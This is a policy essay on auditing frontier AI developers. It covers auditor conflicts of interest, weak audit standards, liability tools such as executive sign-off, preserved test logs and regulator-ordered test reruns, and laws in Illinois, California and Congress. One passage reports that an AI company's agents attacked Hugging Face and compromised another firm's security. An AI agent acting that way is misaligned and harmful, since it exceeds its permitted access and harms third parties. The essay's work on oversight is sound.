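### Scarce auditors, unsettled standards and empty audits

An auditor of frontier AI may need to understand AI testing, computer security and biological weapons. But many people with these skills hold shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in a company they audit, but would let other team members own shares if they disclosed them. They also suggest training academic researchers as auditors.

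Auditors usually have much less money than the companies they audit, so they may turn down the most dangerous models for fear of a lawsuit. Governments could test models themselves, but Third Way's *Check Before Launch*, which argues for mandatory vetting before release, describes the federal testing center as short of staff and resources.

Auditors also lack an accepted, detailed standard for judging whether a developer's safety work is good enough. If a standard is too loose, companies can shop for a lenient auditor.

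AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a conservative think tank's comparison of the California, New York and Illinois laws, calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. That speed is a good reason not to write particular tests into law, but it is a weaker objection to auditing whether a company followed its own framework, because the company can update the framework as its methods improve.

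Auditing companies against their own promises can become a formality. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, says audits under the Illinois law will confirm that companies comply with "their own standards". A developer that promises little could pass every year. Daniel King, of the Foundation for American Innovation, compares this kind of audit to glancing at an essay to see whether the student answered the question, which is much quicker than judging whether the argument is sound.

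A clean audit might also reassure readers more than it should. Brundage and colleagues describe an "expectations gap" in financial auditing, in which the public thinks an audit guarantees there is no fraud, but auditors promise much less. If a level 1 auditor of an AI company reports finding no problems, readers could easily forget that the auditor wasn't looking for deception.

### Stronger liability without a full audit

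Lawmakers could instead make false statements easier to detect and prove.

One option is to make a named executive sign each system card. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company must personally certify its financial reports. A similar rule could require an AI executive to certify that they had asked the testers whether the card was accurate. The company could then no longer protect itself by keeping the card's writers poorly informed. A personal penalty for signing a false card would also deter a manager whose bonus for an early release was larger than their share of the company's loss. But the signature would add little if the testers were sincerely wrong.

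A duty to substantiate claims, like the one in consumer-protection law, would help when nobody can show what the correct result was. But the two sides would still argue about how much evidence was enough for a broad claim, such as "our model cannot help a novice build a weapon".

A duty to preserve test logs would keep evidence from being lost before anyone asked for it. The logs would have to cover every run, including those the developer left out of the system card. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required developers to keep unredacted audit reports for as long as a model was available, plus five years, according to the California Legislature's summary. A similar rule for test logs would keep them available through an investigation as slow as the SEC's case against Boeing.

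Rewards for whistleblowers would increase the chance that someone exposes a lie. If they doubled the detection probability from 10% to 20%, the loss needed to deter the $100 million lie would fall from $1 billion to $500 million. Adding perfect inspections of a quarter of developers would raise the detection probability to 40% and lower the required loss to $250 million. The reward would have to outweigh the risk to an employee's career, and a share of a $1 million fine might not. Rewards also can't expose a mistake that no employee has noticed.

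Finally, a regulator could have the power to make a developer rerun a test, which would help when outsiders can't get the model or the questions. An attorney general who doubted a score of 12% could order the developer to repeat the test on the saved model while an expert watched. A very different result would suggest that the developer had misreported the score. The expert could also allow ten tries per task instead of one, to see whether an accurate score had misled readers.

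Of these five measures, only the rerun directly tests whether the developer's conclusion was right. But the regulator would need a reason to choose a particular test, and the developer would have to keep the model. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) proposes giving the government a similar power to direct accredited private verifiers to examine a developer for cause. ARI would combine this with government-assigned audits.

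### Audit duties in law and in proposals

Illinois will be the first state to combine a ban on false safety statements with yearly audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on July 6, 2026, and the audits begin on January 1, 2028. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), developers must publish a summary and a redacted version of each audit report within 30 days of receiving it, and give the report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency.

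The only official who can sue under the Act will therefore receive each year an outsider's account of every large developer's compliance. That account should make it much easier to catch a developer that falsely claims to have followed its framework. It may do less to expose a false claim about a model's abilities, unless the framework required the developer to test them properly.

California has taken steps toward outside checks since it removed the audit from SB 53. In September 2026 Newsom signed a law creating a system to certify independent verification organizations, according to the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He also signed AB 1405, which creates a registry of AI auditors and, according to a 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, would set minimum standards for audits under other state laws.

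On November 18, two days after California sued OpenAI, the governor's office recommended that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). The recommendations would also let the state order a developer to shut down a model in an emergency. If the state's standards were demanding, a developer could no longer pass an audit by promising little. The legislature has not enacted these proposals, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

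The Carnegie Endowment report that Ziosi co-wrote, published eight days before the recommendations, explains the case for a more gradual approach. Acting too early can entrench ineffective rules, while waiting can leave the public exposed to serious risks. SB 53 is meant to help with this by producing evidence for later laws. The report says the Act gives government bodies the power to verify companies' claims, but concludes that California needs a stronger system for evaluating AI. The law firm Akerman, however, finds no clear mechanism in either California's or New York's law for verifying that developers follow their frameworks.

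On August 21, a few weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted the Act to cover models still in training or evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. This would close a gap, because the July attack had not triggered the Act's reporting duty, but developers would still be monitoring themselves.

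In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress, replacing their June draft. The bill separates the two kinds of audit in King's comparison.

| Law or proposal | Companies covered | What the outsider would assess |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue | Whether the company follows its own framework and the Act |
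| California's November 2026 recommendations | All AI developers | Safety, against standards that the state sets |
| FRONTIER Act, upper tier | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years | Whether the framework and safeguards are adequate, every six months |
| FRONTIER Act, lower tier | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years | Whether the company follows its own framework |

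Companies in the upper tier would choose their own verifiers, but the Department of Commerce would license them and could revoke their licenses for biased or shoddy work. Verifiers would send their findings to the company and the government at the same time, so the company could not hold back a bad report. King, who supports the bill, points out that a company could spend far more than $10 billion and still stay out of the upper tier if it had little revenue.

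The bill would also override new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, so it could block California's recommendations. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, Illinois accepts federal rules in place of its own only if they require audits at least as rigorous. That condition would not protect the Illinois law if Congress overrode it.

Roll Call reported that the June draft included a penalty of up to $1 million a day, much larger than those in the state laws. At the maximum rate, a violation would have to last 308 days for the penalty to reach the loss needed in the example with inspections.

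In September, Senate negotiators were considering a stronger measure that would let the government block the release of unsafe models and would also override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the negotiators had not published a text and were still arguing over who should run the safety tests. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models.
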